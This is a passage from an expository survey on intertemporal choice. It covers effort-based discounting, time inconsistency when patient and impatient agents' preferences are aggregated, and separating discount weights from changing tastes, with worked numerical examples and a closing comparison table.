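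#### Concern that takes effort

In these models, an agent's concern for its later selves is simply part of its preferences. *Constrained Optimal Discounting* (Noor and Takeoka, 2026) treats it as the product of mental effort. The agent has a limited capacity for this effort, and it chooses how much to empathise with each later self by weighing the discounted utility this adds against the mental effort it requires.

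Suppose an agent chooses the weight $D$ it gives a later reward, with a penalty of $10D^2$. For a reward of $r$, it maximises $Dr - 10D^2$ by choosing $D = r/20$, so it gives a later reward of 10 a weight of 0.5 and a later reward of 6 a weight of 0.3. On day 0, when both rewards are in the future, the 10 is worth 5 and the 6 is worth 1.8, so the agent plans to wait for the 10. On day 1 the 6 is available immediately and worth its full value, while the 10 is still in the future and worth 5, so the agent takes the 6.

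No generalized objective can describe this agent, because its weights depend on the rewards as well as the dates. When its capacity runs out, the weights also depend on the other rewards it expects. Noor and Takeoka describe an agent that prefers 300 in two periods to 100 now. If both plans also include 200 in the next period, its preference may reverse, because thinking about the 200 leaves less capacity for appreciating the 300. The agent can still rank all its options on any one date without cycles.

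If effort explains low weights, they look more like a limitation than a considered view about the future. Noor and Takeoka quote the economist A. C. Pigou, who wrote that "our telescopic faculty is defective". But easing the limitation doesn't necessarily bring an agent closer to a shared ranking. In their three-period saving problem, giving the agent more capacity at every date can make it more inconsistent, and a sophisticated agent may then save less at the start.

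### Averaging patient and impatient agents

Fairness between people, or between parts of one mind, causes a second conflict. For the same two exponential discounters, with $c = 0.9$ and $c = 0.5$, the average weight falls over the first four days of delay to 70, 76, 81 and then 84 per cent of its value the day before. This percentage rises towards 90 as the more impatient discounter contributes less and less to the average.

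Jackson and Yariv prove that if people differ at all in their discounting, averaging their preferences is time inconsistent, and so is every other way of combining them that respects unanimous agreement and isn't a dictatorship. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), they had people choose for others as "social planners". Three quarters of the planners showed a present bias and fewer than 2 per cent were time consistent. *Collective Time Preferences* extends the theorem to a single decision-maker with several "personalities".

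Jackson and Yariv build time invariance into their definition of time consistency, but Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, show how a group can be consistent without it. Each member's influence on day $\tau$ must be proportional to their initial influence times $c^{\tau}$, where $c$ is that member's discount factor. If the two discounters start with equal influence, the impatient one has 36 per cent of the influence on day 1, 24 per cent on day 2 and 5 per cent on day 5.

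Millner and Heal give an example in which equal influence on every date looks worse than this arrangement, which may seem unfair to the impatient member. Ada and Bertha are twins who inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner gives each half. Ada is impatient and spends much of her share over the next ten years, while Bertha saves. A planner who then weighs the sisters equally again has a reason to transfer some of Bertha's savings to Ada, whereas a time-consistent planner leaves the original division alone. Millner and Heal find time invariance more plausible when the decision passes from one group to another, as between generations.

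Another way to combine two discounters is to multiply their weights and take the square root. Chambers, Echenique and Miller (2021), in *Decreasing impatience*, prove that, for single dated rewards, geometric averages of this kind are the only rules that respect unanimity, compare two dates using only the members' weights on those dates, and are time consistent. For the pair with 0.9 and 0.5, the result is an exponential discounter with $c = \sqrt{0.45} \approx 0.67$.

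But the geometric average can override unanimous preferences when a plan contains more than one reward. Suppose the pair can have either 14 on day 1 or both 4.6 on day 0 and 10 on day 2.

| | 14 on day 1 | 4.6 on day 0 and 10 on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient member, $c = 0.9$ | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| Impatient member, $c = 0.5$ | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| Geometric average, $c \approx 0.67$ | 9.4 | 9.1 |

Both members prefer the two rewards, yet the rule selects the 14. An ordinary average would match their shared preference, but it would have to either change its plans or give up time invariance. Giving up time invariance seems easiest to accept for an agent that combines two systems in one mind, since fairness doesn't require both systems to have the same influence forever.

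Chambers and colleagues also show that averaging exponential weights can't produce quasi-hyperbolic ones if everybody gives the future some weight. But if one member of a two-member committee cares only about today and the other doesn't discount at all, their average weights are 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, the same as those of the agent with the 6 and the 10. That agent behaves like a committee in which each member keeps a constant discount factor.

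### Separating the weights from the tastes

The analysis of these conflicts assumes that tastes stay the same, but a new government may have different tastes and often keeps its predecessor's discount rates. Webb (2026), in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, asks what principle could justify keeping them. Webb defines a dynamic preference as a collection of rankings, one for each decision date. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, a review of research on combining the preferences of people who discount differently, similarly recommends representing a decision-maker by a sequence of utility functions. In Webb's main model, the discount function depends only on delay and is the same on every decision date, while the utility of outcomes may change between dates.

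Webb uses comparisons called time tradeoffs to observe the weights separately from the tastes. Suppose a minister finds two plans equally good, one with a poor bus service in years 1 and 2 and the other with the same poor service in years 8 to 10. Both plans then improve the service to the same good standard. If the minister now prefers the first plan, years 1 and 2 have more weight than years 8 to 10. This holds however much the minister cares about buses, as long as good buses are better than poor ones, because both plans receive the same improvement.

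Two conditions restrict how the agent compares the weights of two periods. Time tradeoff invariance requires that moving the decision date and both periods by the same amount never changes which period has more weight. Together with some standard conditions, it holds exactly when the agent applies the same discount function at every decision date, even as its tastes change. Time tradeoff consistency requires that moving only the decision date never changes which period has more weight. Adding this condition forces the discount rate to be constant.

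Halevy's conditions concern single payments and compare preferences directly, so a change of taste can violate them. Webb's conditions apply to whole streams of outcomes and are unaffected by such changes. A government with a constant discount rate may still abandon its predecessor's plans, but only because it wants different things. Webb's decision-makers don't foresee these changes, so they can satisfy both conditions but still fail the requirement of a correct forecast.

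Webb reports that the United States uses a constant rate of 2 per cent a year for public projects, while the United Kingdom uses 3.5 per cent for delays of up to 30 years, 3 per cent for 31 to 75 years and 2.5 per cent beyond that. Suppose the British government must choose between a benefit of 100 in 30 years and one of 103.2 in 31 years. The extra year falls in the 3 per cent band, so the government chooses the later benefit because it exceeds 103. Ten years later, both delays fall in the 3.5 per cent band. The later benefit would now have to exceed 103.5, so the government would choose the earlier one under the same schedule, even if no minister's preferences have changed.

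### The agents compared

The table applies the five requirements to the main agents from earlier sections. The agents with the restarting hyperbola and the sliding horizon use the same rule on every date, but they fail the fourth requirement because they have no shared ranking. Only the last row involves a predictor, and its agent reasons causally.

| Agent | Coherent at each date | Correct forecast | Shared ranking | Shared ranking that ignores the calendar | Approves of its policy on every date |
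|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Hyperbola frozen on day 0 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Hyperbola that restarts each day | yes | only if sophisticated | no | no | no |
| Sliding horizon of two days | yes | only if sophisticated | no | no | no |
| Next reward only | yes | makes no difference | no | no | yes, through indifference |
| Exponential, facing a policy-reading predictor | yes | yes, if it foresees two-boxing | yes | yes | no |
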